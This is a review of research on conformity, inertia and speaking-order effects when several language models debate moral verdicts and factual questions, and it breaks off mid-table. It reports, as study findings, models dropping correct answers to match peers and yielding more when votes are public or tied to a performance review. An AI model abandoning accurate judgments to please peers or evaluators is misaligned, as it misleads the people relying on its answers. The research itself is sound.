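GPT has the highest inertia and also the highest conformity within a round. The workshop version, *Conformity, Inertia, and Value Alignment in Multi-Turn LLM Deliberation*, described GPT as two to three times more resistant to change than the other models, but this is true only of verdicts GPT has already stated.

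A simplified version of Mara's case shows how large these effects are. Suppose only two verdicts are possible, and GPT on its own would say "at fault" with a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4 (0.25). If an earlier speaker says "at fault", GPT's odds of saying it rise to 0.25 × 8.68 = 2.17, a probability of 68%. From the same 20% starting point, the probability would rise to 57% for Gemini and 21% for Claude. If two earlier speakers both said "at fault", GPT would say it 95% of the time.

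Now suppose the debate is synchronous and GPT has already answered "not at fault" in the first round. Inertia raises its odds of giving the same answer from 4 to about 33. Reading one opposing verdict from the previous round lowers them only to about 26, so GPT has a 96% probability of repeating its answer. The opposing opinion is the same as in the earlier version of the example, but here GPT reads it after giving its first answer instead of before.

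A single earlier speaker has limited influence, however. If GPT would have given a verdict only 5% of the time, hearing it once in the current round raises the probability to 31%. Conformity has the most effect when a model was already somewhat likely to give the earlier speaker's verdict.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen checked whether the regression needed all these terms using the AIC, a standard score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Adding inertia and adding conformity each improved the score greatly. Giving each model its own conformity coefficients improved it much more than separating the current round from earlier ones. Letting inertia and conformity interact improved the fit further. The interaction was positive for all three models, so an agent is especially likely to repeat a verdict when others have also expressed it.

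The odds ratios probably overstate inertia, meaning how much agents stick to a verdict *because* they have already stated it. The regression has a term for each model's general preferences and a term for each case, but none for a particular model's view of a particular case. If Claude has a stable opinion about Mara and would give it every time it was asked afresh, the regression counts the repetition as inertia.

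Pooling all the debates can also hide effects. Claude's within-round odds ratio of 1.05 suggests that earlier speakers have almost no influence on it, yet its agreement with GPT fell from 66% to 40% when it spoke second, a reduction of about two thirds in the odds. Including the interaction in the regression lowers Claude's odds ratio to 0.82, which is at least in the same direction as that drop. The remaining gap suggests that Claude responds differently to GPT than to other speakers, and the regression has no term for that difference.

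### Whether agents come to share reasons

If agents changed their verdicts because of one another's arguments, their explanations should become more alike. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each explanation from the synchronous debates with up to five values from a list of 48, such as "personal autonomy" or "honest communication". To measure how similar two explanations were, they divided the number of values the explanations shared by the number of distinct values across both. If two explanations have five values each and share three, their similarity is 3/7, or 0.43.

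GPT appealed more often to personal boundaries and autonomy, while Claude and Gemini put more weight on empathy and constructive dialogue. In debates that began with disagreement and ended in consensus, the models' explanations became more alike. They changed much less in debates that never reached consensus.

| Pair | Consensus reached: first → last round | No consensus: first → last round |
|---|---|---|
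| Claude and GPT | 0.345 → 0.453 | 0.286 → 0.304 |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.268 → 0.431 | 0.269 → 0.305 |
| GPT and Gemini | 0.274 → 0.418 | 0.229 → 0.270 |

After changing their verdicts, Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT's language of personal liberty. When GPT changed its verdict, the value it most often adopted was empathy.

Sharing a verdict is enough to explain why the agents' values converged, even though the convergence looks like persuasion. An agent that changes its verdict for any reason then has to justify the new one, and certain values go naturally with certain verdicts. Across all rounds in which two agents agreed, the average similarity between their values was 0.484 for Claude and GPT, 0.443 for Claude and Gemini, and 0.420 for GPT and Gemini. Most of these agreements came in the first round, before the agents had read anything from each other. Agents that came to agree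 through debate ended up no closer in their values than these averages.

The labels are also noisy. When Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated the labelling, its two sets of labels had a similarity of only 0.638. The similarity between human labels and the model's was 0.533. The main pattern still appeared when GPT-5 was the judge instead.

### Different instructions and different models

Models might yield or resist simply because they are following the prompt. The standard instructions described consensus as desirable but gave priority to reaching the correct verdict. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen removed this passage and repeated the synchronous debates, revision rates hardly changed.

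Telling agents that consensus and correctness were equally important had a larger effect. GPT revised its verdict about five times as often against Claude and eighteen times as often against Gemini, though still less often than either opponent. Yet the groups did not reach consensus much more often, and sometimes the agents swapped positions. If one agent blames Mara and the other clears her, and both change their verdicts in the same round, they still disagree. A round-robin makes this less likely because the second speaker can see that the first has already changed its verdict.

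Telling agents to win the debate had the opposite effect. GPT then never changed its verdict, and consensus became rarer. In a further experiment, telling the models to emphasise empathy made them all mention it more often but left their revision rates about the same. GPT remained the least likely of the three to change its verdict. All these experiments used synchronous debate, so they do not show whether a prompt could stop GPT from following Claude in a round-robin, where its conformity was strongest.

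DeepSeek-V3.2 resembled GPT in synchronous debate, where it made very few revisions and strongly preferred "not at fault". Its inertia coefficient of 2.29 corresponds to an odds ratio of almost 10, higher than GPT's. Sachdeva and van Nuenen describe it as lacking conformity, but they report conformity coefficients of 0.88 for earlier rounds and 0.50 for the current one. If these are on the same scale as the others, they correspond to odds ratios of 2.4 and 1.6, which would mean some conformity, though far less than GPT shows within a round.

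The Llama models offer limited evidence about the effect of size. The 8-billion-parameter model revised its verdict more than any other model, in 45% of cases, but failed to reach consensus in 28–31% of cases. The 70-billion-parameter model failed in only 8–15%. The smaller model often changed its verdict without moving closer to its opponent's. A high revision rate therefore doesn't necessarily show openness to argument, and may partly reflect instability.

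### How much of this could be chance

Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate only once, but this hardly affects the totals. With 1,000 cases, random sampling typically moves a percentage by no more than about 1.6 points, and the results for Claude and GPT differ by about 50 points between the two speaking orders.

On a single case, however, an apparent order effect may be sampling noise. Testing this would require running each order several times and checking whether verdicts differ more between orders than between runs of the same order.

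A model's verdict can change between runs even when it answers alone. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's three-run test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdict varied in 6.2% of cases, compared with about 4% for GPT-4.1. The debates probably had more of this noise, because they ran at temperature 1 instead of 0.4 and used the posts that had divided human readers most. Some verdicts are also much more fragile than others. Small rewrites of a post changed 54.0% of "nobody at fault" verdicts but only 8.9% of "not at fault" verdicts.

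In the synchronous experiments, GPT judged all 1,000 cases twice before seeing another model's answer, once as Claude's opponent and once as Gemini's. It chose "not at fault" in 78.8% of cases the first time and 84.9% the second, so at least 61 cases must have received different verdicts. Hearing another opinion cannot have caused this shift, and random sampling is an unlikely explanation. Even if a fifth of the verdicts had changed at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out, and the total would typically have moved by less than 1.5 points. The prompts were the same except perhaps for the agent's number, and neither Claude nor Gemini shifted by more than about a point between its two experiments.

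Sachdeva and van Nuenen also had the models judge the cases alone, but with a differently worded prompt that asked for one paragraph instead of two. A change between that answer and the first answer in a debate could therefore come from the wording. GPT-4.1 is very sensitive to such details. In the van Nuenen and Sachdeva study, moving identical instructions from the user's message to the system prompt changed 39% of its verdicts on a sample of 100 unaltered posts. Small differences between the synchronous and round-robin instructions could also account for part of the gap between those two protocols. Wording is less of a problem when comparing two round-robin orders, whose instructions differ only in the agent's place in the queue.

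Every debate was between different models, so the results also give little evidence about how a panel of identical copies would behave. GPT follows Claude, but it might not follow another copy of GPT. The high conformity within rounds suggests that it would, at least when the first copy gives a verdict that the second already finds plausible.

### Whether newer models behave the same way

All three main models date from early 2025 or before, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen themselves call them outdated. No one appears to have repeated the 1,000-case test with current models. The closest match is a course project, *moral choice and collective reasoning*, which set out to examine first-speaker bias in debates between pairs of newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its dilemmas are far from everyday life, though, because the models have to decide which of two groups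 of AI models to save from permanent shutdown. *When Order Matters* (2026) reports that speaking first also gives an agent more influence over the group's final answer on questions with known answers.

Newer models usually reason at length before answering, but early evidence gives little support for the idea that this makes them less dependent on how a discussion is set up. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four reasoning models on their forum cases and found that 19.4% of verdicts still changed with the format of the prompt, only slightly fewer than for ordinary models. Verdicts were also less stable in cases where the models stopped to recheck their conclusions, probably because they rechecked mainly when a case was ambiguous. None of these tests involved a second agent, so they don't show whether a reasoning model in GPT's place would still adopt Claude's verdict.

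## Other experiments on speaking order and procedure

In the forum disputes, GPT usually followed Claude when Claude spoke first, but Claude seemed to move away from GPT when GPT spoke first. In experiments with other models and questions, the first speaker more consistently had an advantage, although it may fade in long debates.

### Speaking before or after weaker agents

In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao put one strong agent into a round-robin debate with two copies of a weaker model. The strong agent was the model that answered more of the test questions correctly when alone. It spoke either before both weak agents or after them, and nothing else changed. The experiment used ten pairs of strong and weak models, drawn from seven models including GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 3 Flash. Each group debated 798 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks at temperature 0.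 After four rounds, the majority answer counted as the group's answer.

To measure influence, Xu and colleagues also asked each model every question alone. They then looked only at questions where the strong and weak models' individual answers differed and the group settled on one of those two answers, which was about 45% of questions. The strong agent's influence is the percentage of these questions on which the group chose the strong agent's answer. This measure can detect an agent that abandons its opinion before stating it, which a transcript alone cannot show.

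| | Strong agent speaks first | Strong agent speaks last |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent's influence | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| Group's accuracy | 68.8% | 66.4% |

For comparison, the strong models averaged 62.3% accuracy alone and the weak models 41.3%.

In all 40 combinations of model pair and benchmark, the strong agent had more influence when it spoke first, but the difference varied greatly. Speaking first raised its influence by an average of 36 points on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines, but by only 8 points on algebra problems. Agents can check algebra step by step, which may make them rely less on what others have said.

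Accuracy rose much less than influence. A 21-point difference in influence on 45% of the questions means the order changed which side won on about 9% of all questions. If these had been typical disagreements, accuracy would have risen by roughly 4 points, but it rose by only 2.3. The strong agent therefore seems to give up wrong answers somewhat more readily than right ones.

The experiment cannot separate the benefit of speaking first from the harm of speaking last, because it included no synchronous debates and never put the strong agent in the middle. The strong agent was at less of a disadvantage speaking last if it was much more capable than the others. Extending this trend to equally capable agents gives a difference in influence of about 29 points between speaking first and speaking last. A moral panel of copies of one model would be closest to this case, but the experiment included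 no such groups.

### Making an agent less agreeable

In one debate, three agents discussed what determines which standard profile to use for a machine key, a small piece of metal that locks a wheel to a shaft. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly chose the diameter of the shaft when it answered alone. When it spoke after two weak agents that had both chosen the thickness of the key, it gave their answer and did not mention its own. All three agents repeated the wrong answer until the end, so the transcript gives no sign that one of them could answer correctly alone.

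Xu and colleagues then told the strong agent to challenge flaws in the others' reasoning and to resist changing its answer without strong counter-evidence. It now defended the shaft diameter, and both weak agents adopted that answer in the second round. Across all debates where the strong agent spoke last, this instruction raised its influence from 58.8% to 68.4%, recovering almost half of what it lost by not speaking first. The group's accuracy rose from 66.4% to 68.1%. Telling the strong agent to be accommodating instead lowered its influence by 11 points and the group's accuracy by 5 points. Instructions to sound confident or cautious had no consistent effect, so readiness to yield seems to matter more than tone.

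Giving the strong agent more influence did not always help the group. When the weak agents were also told to be accommodating, the strong agent's influence rose further, to 71.4%, but accuracy fell to 67.2%. The weak agents were sometimes right, and the group did worse when they gave in too easily.

### Anchoring that fades

*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025) tested all six speaking orders for three Llama 3.2 agents debating American politics. One agent supported the Republicans, one supported the Democrats, and one had no stated affiliation. They gave opening statements, debated for ten rounds and then gave closing statements. Another model, Mistral 7B, rated from 1 to 7 how strongly each contribution agreed with a statement about the topic.

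Speaking order significantly affected the average ratings on abortion, climate change and gun violence. If order had no effect, differences this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time for gun violence and less than 0.02% of the time for the other two topics. All three agents leaned further right in their opening statements and first rounds when the Republican opened, and further left when the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, their attitudes tended to be the same whether an opinionated agent or the neutral one had opened.

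In Hartmann and Rafiee Rad's averaging model, the first speaker's advantage lasts because participants don't stay attached to their starting opinions. The advantage can disappear when they do, as in the Friedkin-Johnsen model. Suppose again that A starts by rating Mara's blame at 90, while B and C start at 20. Each speaker now gives a number halfway between their own starting opinion and the average of the others' latest numbers.

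| Speaking order | Round 1 | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A 90, B 55, C 46 | A 62, B 34, C 34 |
| C, B, A | C 20, B 20, A 55 | A 62, B 34, C 34 |

If a number above 50 counts as a vote of "at fault", the group finds Mara at fault by two votes to one after the first round when A speaks first, and not at fault by two to one when C speaks first. From the second round on, it finds her not at fault in both orders.

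Something similar may have happened in the political debates, where each agent's persona gave it a fixed position to return to. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's forum debates, agents had no assigned position, and many round-robins ended after a single round, so even temporary anchoring could decide the result.

Bandaru and colleagues found that announcing the last turn as a closing statement changed the agents' attitudes, and in particular moved the Republican agent towards the Democrat's position. This announcement may therefore have hidden some lasting anchoring, and may partly explain why the effect of speaking order had faded after ten rounds of debate.

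### The order in which an agent reads opinions

Even in synchronous debate, the program must list the agents' answers in some order. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, had ten agents solve a problem separately, read one another's solutions and answer again. Moving the correct solutions to the end of the list raised accuracy on logic puzzles from 41% to 64% for a small Qwen model, and from 87% to 90% for GPT-4o mini.

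In a more extreme test, a slightly larger Qwen model read 40 correct and 40 incorrect solutions to a puzzle about the ages of seven vehicles. It answered correctly 94% of the time when the correct solutions came last and never when the incorrect ones did. Ten incorrect solutions placed after 40 correct ones were enough to cut its accuracy from 100% to 50%. With short lists, the last solution decided almost everything:

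| Solutions in reading order | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Right | 100% |
| Right, wrong | 6% |
| Right, wrong, right | 94% |
| Right, wrong, right, wrong | 4% |

This recency effect can occur together with the first speaker's advantage, although the two seem contradictory. Xu and colleagues point out that the agents in Zhang's experiment wrote their solutions independently, so the reading order could not affect the solutions' content. In a round-robin, the speaking order changes what later speakers say.

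In Hartmann and Rafiee Rad's model, the first speaker and the most recent speaker both have extra influence. After A and B have spoken, C gives B's announcement twice the weight of A's because B spoke more recently. But B had already moved towards A's opinion before speaking, so A's starting opinion counts twice as much as B's. If B had written its opinion without hearing A, B's starting opinion would count twice as much as A's.

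A synchronous first round removes the first speaker's advantage but can still favour whichever answer appears last. Shuffling the list of answers separately for each agent would prevent the same answer from always coming last. Zhang and colleagues found that fixed and random orders were about equally accurate, but that agents agreed more under the fixed order. A fixed order may pull all agents towards the same answer, which would increase agreement within a run without making the group more accurate.

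Zhang and colleagues also propose putting the most widely shared answer last, since in practice nobody knows which answer is correct. This order improved accuracy on most of their tests, usually by a few points. On a moral question, it would strengthen the verdict that was already most common.

### Voting and consensus rules

In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared seven rules for turning members' answers into a group result, using groups of three Llama 3 agents and keeping everything else the same. Under the three consensus rules, discussion ended once more than half, more than two thirds or all of the agents agreed. Under the four voting rules, agents talked for three rounds before voting on the proposed answers.

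With the smaller Llama model, consensus rules were 2.8 points more accurate than voting rules on knowledge questions but 13.2 points less accurate on reasoning questions. Voting's advantage on the three reasoning benchmarks was 26.4, 13.1 and 0.2 points. The largest gap arose at least partly because the smaller model failed to follow its instructions under the consensus rules. It disappeared with the larger Llama model, which did follow them.

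Groups using consensus rules needed only 1.42 rounds on average, which leaves little time for early anchoring to fade. Kaesberg and colleagues noticed that later agents often improved the first agent's answer instead of proposing their own. When every agent had to draft an answer before reading the others', accuracy on one reasoning benchmark rose by about 3 points. It rose by 7 points when, in addition, agents stopped discussing and saw only one another's solutions from the previous round. More rounds of discussion before a vote slightly lowered accuracy.

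Hiding the agents' answers and sharing only their reasoning lowered accuracy by 6 points and made the final answers more alike. Agents can evidently converge without being shown one another's answers, though their reasoning often reveals those answers anyway.

One of the voting rules, approval voting, lets agents vote for as many answers as they like. It failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases because agents approved so many answers that ties were common. An agent's approval of a proposal may therefore be weak evidence that it prefers that proposal to the alternatives.

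### A moderator and a forced vote

In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) raised the rate of full consensus on moral dilemmas from 6% to 95% by changing the procedure. Three agents represented the person making the decision, the person most affected and a third party. A prompt told each agent to describe the people involved, the likely consequences and the uncertainties before deciding. The five scenarios, which included a whistleblower at a drug company and an engineer working on self-driving cars, were designed to create conflict between the three roles.

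| Procedure | Full consensus |
|---|---|
| Agents debate and choose from a fixed list of actions | 6% |
| Agents may also propose new actions | 9% |
| A moderator writes a compromise, which agents accept, accept with changes or reject | 0% |
| The moderator includes the requested changes, and agents must accept or reject the result | 95.1% |

The last figure covers the 82 of 100 debates that reached the final vote. In 78 of them, all three agents accepted the proposal.

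Cooper and Velásquez take this as evidence that agents revise their positions when someone addresses their objections. The moderator's final proposals dealt with nearly all the requested changes. Only four of the 246 individual votes were rejections, and all four came from agents whose interests the proposal seriously harmed. On this view, the agents did not approve everything automatically, and their few rejections were signs of real conflicts that a person should examine.

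But the final procedure changed two things at once. The moderator revised the compromise, and the agents could no longer accept it with changes. No agent had rejected the original compromise outright, so they might have accepted it unanimously if they had been forced to accept or reject it as it stood. A forced vote on the original compromise would test this. Another useful test would be to show the same agents an equally polished proposal for the opposite action.

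The moderator also has more power than any first speaker, because it writes the only proposal the agents vote on. In a check using one of the two agent models, replacing the moderator with a model from another company barely changed the consensus rate (88% compared with 90%). Both moderators could therefore obtain agreement, but the agents may have agreed to different actions under each.

Consensus also depended on how the agents were told to reason. On 30 further dilemmas, all agents accepted the final proposal in 52% of debates with the narrative prompt, 63% with a prompt that simply told them to think step by step, and 32% with an automatically optimised version of the step-by-step prompt. Cooper and Velásquez warn that agreement produced by a procedure "is not stakeholder consent", and they do not treat the highest possible agreement as the goal.

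Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, similarly argue that consensus can result from imitation or from one agent's dominance. They propose measures of how agents reach it. One is based on how often agents move towards each other's previous positions, and ranges from 0, when influence is evenly spread, to 1, when one agent has all of it. Another detects debates in which most of the convergence happens in a single round.

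These measures would miss the simplest kind of anchoring, in which B and C adopt A's verdict in their first answers and so never change a stated position. Asking each agent separately for its verdict before the discussion, as Xu and colleagues did, would reveal the verdicts B and C had abandoned.

### What factual benchmarks can show about moral cases

Factual benchmarks can show that agents abandon answers they would have given alone, and whether this makes the group less accurate. Agents probably also defer on moral questions, because they never see the answer key in either case, but how strongly they defer may differ. Speaking order had its smallest effect on algebra, where agents can check one another's work. If that is why the effect was small, it could be large for moral verdicts, which no calculation can confirm. It could also vary with the model, as Claude's response to GPT suggests.

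The benchmarks cannot show which agent should have more influence on a moral question. On factual questions, an answer key identifies the strongest agent, so it helps to let that agent speak first or tell it to resist the others. If A blames Mara while B and C clear her, telling A to be stubborn improves the verdict only if A is right. Collecting independent answers before the discussion and shuffling the order in which agents read them do not require deciding which agent should have more influence.

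## How models respond to agreement and opposition from peers

When an agent drops its verdict, the transcript rarely shows whether the agent found an argument convincing, deferred to the majority or never held the verdict firmly. Psychologists faced the same problem when they studied people, and researchers have since adapted the psychologists' experiments to language models.

### Yielding to be right and yielding to fit in

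In the experiments that the psychologist Solomon Asch described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), a participant sat in a group and said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The other members worked for Asch and answered first. On some trials they all named the same wrong line, and participants agreed with them on about 32% of those trials. Three quarters of participants agreed with a wrong answer at least once, according to *Conformity*, by the open-science organisation FORRT. When one other member gave the right answer, participants followed the majority only about 5% of the time.

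*The power of social influence* replicated a line-comparison experiment and found an error rate of 33%, or 25% when money was at stake. Participants also followed the group 38% of the time on political opinions, so group pressure can matter even when a question has no correct answer. Results have been less consistent for tasks more ambiguous than comparing lines (*The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*).

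In 1955, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons people yield to a group. Under informational influence, people treat the group's answer as evidence of what is true, as when agent B blames Mara because A has probably noticed something B missed. Under normative influence, they want acceptance or want to avoid conflict, and may privately think the group is wrong. An example would be B blaming Mara to avoid a quarrel.

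Language models learned from the writing of people who want to be liked, so they could reproduce those people's behaviour even if they have no such wish themselves. Informational yielding is less reasonable when a panel consists of copies of one model, because the copies tend to overlook the same things and a second copy's agreement adds little evidence.

### How far away the opposing view is

*Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) reports three studies of how eight models revise their moral judgments on 78 dilemmas, ranging from trolley problems to everyday social situations. Each model answered with a digit from 1 (a strong preference for one option) to 7 (a strong preference for the other). For seven of the models, Wang and Koch read the probability of each digit from the scores the model computes before it writes anything. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does not expose these scores, so they sampled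 20 answers instead. Probabilities can show that a model has become less sure of an answer it still gives.

In Study 1, the model saw its own earlier answer and a short argument for a different position. It often adopted the new position when that position was close to its own. When the argument favoured a position two steps away, the probability of Sonnet 4.5's original answer fell by 54 percentage points and that of the proposed answer rose by 39. At four steps, the original answer still lost 35 points, but almost none of that probability went to the proposed answer, which gained 0.2 points.

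Wang and Koch also measured how far each model's average answer moved toward the proposed position, as a share of the initial gap. In six of the eight models, the answer moved 31–50% of the way when the gap was up to two steps, but only 7–24% when it was four or more. Some of these models still moved about the same number of steps in both cases, since half of a two-step gap and a fifth of a five-step gap are both one step. Of the other two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 covered a larger share of long gaps than of short ones, and Qwen-2.5 covered about the same share of both.

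Most of the language models roughly followed the halfway rule in Hartmann and Rafiee Rad's simplest model only when a peer's view was close to their own. In this respect they are more like the Hegselmann-Krause model. An extreme opening verdict may therefore anchor a discussion less than the averaging models predict.

Distance is hard to separate from firmness, though, because a view on the other side of the scale can be close only if the model started near the middle, and six steps away only if it started at one end. Wang and Koch allowed for this in a regression that included the model's starting position and confidence. Greater distance was still associated with less movement to the proposed answer in seven models, and the association was significant in five of them.

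### Whose view it is

In Study 2, Wang and Koch planted an answer that the model had considered possible but had not preferred. The prompt attributed it to the model itself ("your previous answer"), to the user, or to another AI assistant. The table shows how often the planted answer then became more probable than the model's real preference.

| Model | Attributed to the model | Attributed to the user | Attributed to another AI |
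|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 18% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 14% | 10% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41% | 13% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% |

This helps with a problem in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's estimates, which cannot separate inertia from a stable opinion. In Study 2 the planted answer went against the model's preference, so a stable opinion cannot explain why the model adopted it more often when the prompt called it the model's own. Inertia in the strict sense therefore exists, and it was very strong in GPT-4o. In GPT-5.4, calling the answer the model's own added only five points compared with attributing it to another AI.

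The newer models resisted a false memory, but they often adopted a planted position when the prompt told them to consider it and evaluate it carefully. GPT-5.4 adopted it 85% of the time, Phi-4 97%, and the other newer models between 53% and 73%. A system prompt that happens to mention one verdict could therefore influence an agent more than its own earlier answer does.

Wang and Koch then tested whether models kept the planted answers after being given an argument for the answer they had originally preferred. Seven models kept the planted answer in 26–47% of the cases where they had adopted it, and Qwen-2.5 kept it in 86%. An accidental early answer can therefore persist even after a reply that agrees with the model's own leaning. However, the prompt containing the reply also repeated the line that had introduced the planted answer, which may have helped it persist. In some of these cases,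 the model may also have found two answers almost equally good.

### One agent among three peers

Study 3 placed an agent in a discussion with three others running on the same model. The agent answered first, the other three argued for positions that Wang and Koch had assigned them, and the agent answered again. Supporters argued for positions on the agent's side of the scale, and opponents argued for positions on the other side. Wang and Koch counted a case as conformity if the probability of the agent's initial answer ended below 50%.

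| Supporters and opponents | Five more capable models | Two less capable models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 14.5% | 25.9% |
| 2 and 1 | 8.7% | 40.2% |
| 1 and 2 | 7.3% | 69.1% |
| 0 and 3 | 41.5% | 91.5% |

The less capable models, Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5, yielded more with each additional opponent. The more capable models mostly held out against a majority but yielded much more often when no peer agreed with them. The more capable models also varied widely. Under unanimous opposition, GPT-5.4 abandoned its answer in 60% of cases and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini in only 14%. Only two models were in the less capable group, so the study is weak evidence that capability explains the contrast.

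The more capable models changed their answers in 14.5% of cases even when all their peers supported them. The measure counts any move away from the exact initial answer, including a move further in the same direction, and some supporters argued for a more extreme position than the agent's own. The agents may also have changed their answers because they had to answer twice. Opposition therefore probably caused fewer changes than the 41.5% figure suggests.

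Asch's participants resisted the group much better when they had an ally. Four of the five more capable models also resisted better with an ally, and they were firmer with one ally and two opponents than with three supporters. GPT-4o gave up its answer in 2.9% of cases with a single ally, compared with 19.1% when all three peers supported it. Opposition may have prompted the models to defend their exact answer, whereas a group of supporters could have drawn them towards a stronger version of it.

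If having an ally helps an agent keep dissenting, a larger panel might preserve a disagreement that a smaller one would quickly eliminate. When three agents split two to one over Mara, the agent in the minority faces unanimous opposition, whereas when five agents split three to two, each agent in the minority has an ally.

The agent in Study 3 always answered before it read anyone else's answer, as in the first round of a synchronous debate. The results may not apply to a round-robin, where GPT-4.1 followed earlier speakers much more readily.

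### Separating conformity from persuasion

Researchers can isolate normative influence by asking a model a question with no right answer and giving it no arguments. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) asked models to vote on whether a group should display an apple or a banana in a room. They assigned the model a private preference in the prompt and told it that several other people preferred the other fruit. They then told it either that the vote was secret or that the whole group would see it.

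When four peers disagreed with them, four of six models followed the peers more often if the vote was public. A public vote adds no information about fruit, so this increase looks like normative conformity. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to a public vote, but it yielded much more often when the prompt also said that the vote would count in its performance review. Four models yielded more often when the prompt said they would work with the same people again.

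Bito and colleagues also found that a history of support can give a speaker more influence. They added transcripts of earlier meetings in which one agent spoke first, others agreed and its proposal won. Four of the six models then followed that agent's preference about fruit more often than a stranger's. In a panel that judges many cases, an agent that often speaks first might gain influence over later cases.

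The experiment is artificial, since no model has a real performance review and the assigned preference about fruit may mean little to it. The models may have been acting out how a person would behave in the scene. Such role-play would still affect a moral panel, because agents in a debate normally see who gave which verdict. In a preliminary analysis of one Llama model, Bito and colleagues found that telling it the vote was public and telling it that its peers were well informed changed activity in its earlier layers in different directions. This suggests that the two kinds of influence may work differently inside the model even when the vote is the same.

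Agents can also change their answers without peer influence. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 multiple-choice questions separately. Even at temperature 0, the copies disagreed on 1,048 of them. On nearly all of these, each copy then answered again under three separate conditions: reconsidering alone, seeing only the others' answers, and seeing both their answers and their reasoning. Comparing the conditions divides the 5,200 cases as follows.

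| What happened | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The agent changed its answer when it reconsidered alone | 37.0% |
| It kept its answer alone but adopted a peer's after seeing only answers | 18.5% |
| It kept its answer in both of those conditions but adopted a peer's after also seeing the reasoning | 9.4% |
| Other patterns of change | 2.8% |
| It never changed its answer | 32.4% |

Because models also change their answers when reconsidering alone, counting every change as conformity would greatly overstate it. Among agents that kept their answer when reconsidering alone, 29.3% adopted a peer's answer without seeing any reasons, which Hao and colleagues call strict conformity. About twice as many agents switched after seeing only peers' answers as switched only after seeing their reasoning. The rate of change without peers varied widely between models, from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74%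 for Qwen3-Plus, so studies need a separate control for each model.

Strict conformity corrected 349 wrong answers and spoiled 295 right ones. In another 316 cases, the agent moved from one wrong answer to another. The changes that required reasoning were no better, with 146 corrections and 166 new errors. After the full exchange, a majority vote was right on 77.35% of all questions, the same as when the agents reconsidered alone. Du and colleagues had found a large benefit from exchanging answers on arithmetic, but they compared the exchange with a vote among agents that had no second chance to answer.

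A model can also change its answer after an argument when the argument is poor. Hao and colleagues selected questions on which GPT-4o was prone to give up right answers, and showed it one peer with a wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64% of the time when the peer gave no explanation, 78% when the peer added text that resembled reasoning but did nothing to solve the problem, and 87% when the peer gave a plausible but wrong explanation. The text that only resembled reasoning had the opposite effect on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which adopted the wrong answer less often than when the peer simply asserted that the answer was correct.

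Moral debates also need a control condition in which the agent answers twice without hearing from peers. Wang and Koch's Study 3 and the forum debates both lacked one, so a changed answer about Mara could reflect conformity, persuasion or chance variation in an undecided model's answers.

### When the peers are the same model

If all agents are copies of one model, they may trust one another more than they would trust other models. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open-weight models a wrong answer that seven peers agreed on, and varied how the prompt described the peers. The models switched to the peers' answer 13.3% of the time when the prompt gave no description, 16.4% when it said the peers belonged to the model's own family, and 6.9% when it said they were GPT models.

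The drop for GPT peers was statistically significant. Ten of the 12 models showed the rise for peers of the same family, but it was not significant. Arbitrary labels had similar effects. Models assigned to a "blue" group yielded to blue peers 16.4% of the time and to green peers 4.2% of the time. When Soffer and colleagues told the models to reason step by step, conformity to peers without labels fell by half, to 6.7%, and most effects of group membership disappeared.

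The evidence suggests at most a small increase in conformity when a panel consists of copies of one model, and only if the prompt tells the agents that they are related. Even a small increase is unfortunate, because agreement among copies deserves less weight than the same agreement among different models.

Soffer and colleagues also tested allies, but their results were less encouraging than Wang and Koch's. One correct peer from the same group as the wrong majority made no difference. When the majority came from the model's own group and the correct peer from the other, the model followed the majority even more often, 21.4% of the time on average. These peers answered before the model did, whereas Wang and Koch's agent had committed to a position beforehand and its allies argued for theirs. These differences may affect whether an ally helps.

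### Resisting wrong peers and learning from right ones

Researchers have mostly treated conformity as a fault to reduce. In 2025, Weng and colleagues introduced BenchForm, a test that measures conformity on reasoning problems under several discussion protocols. They reported that models could conform more when the majority was larger or the interaction was longer, and less when they were given a more independent persona or asked to reflect.

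Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, examined the drawbacks of remedies for conformity. They tested 23 open-weight models with four scripted peers who all gave the same answer. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, when the peers gave a wrong answer, the models switched to it on 22.8% of the questions they had answered correctly alone. A one-line reason from the peers raised this only to 24.9%. The rate was 54.8% on difficult science questions and 71.0% on SimpleQA, where models must recall a fact without answer options.

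Hussain and Nielbo scored each remedy on resistance, the share of right answers that a model keeps when its peers are wrong, and receptivity, the share of wrong answers that it corrects when its peers are right. The table shows the change in each score on MMLU, in percentage points, compared with no remedy.

| Remedy | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
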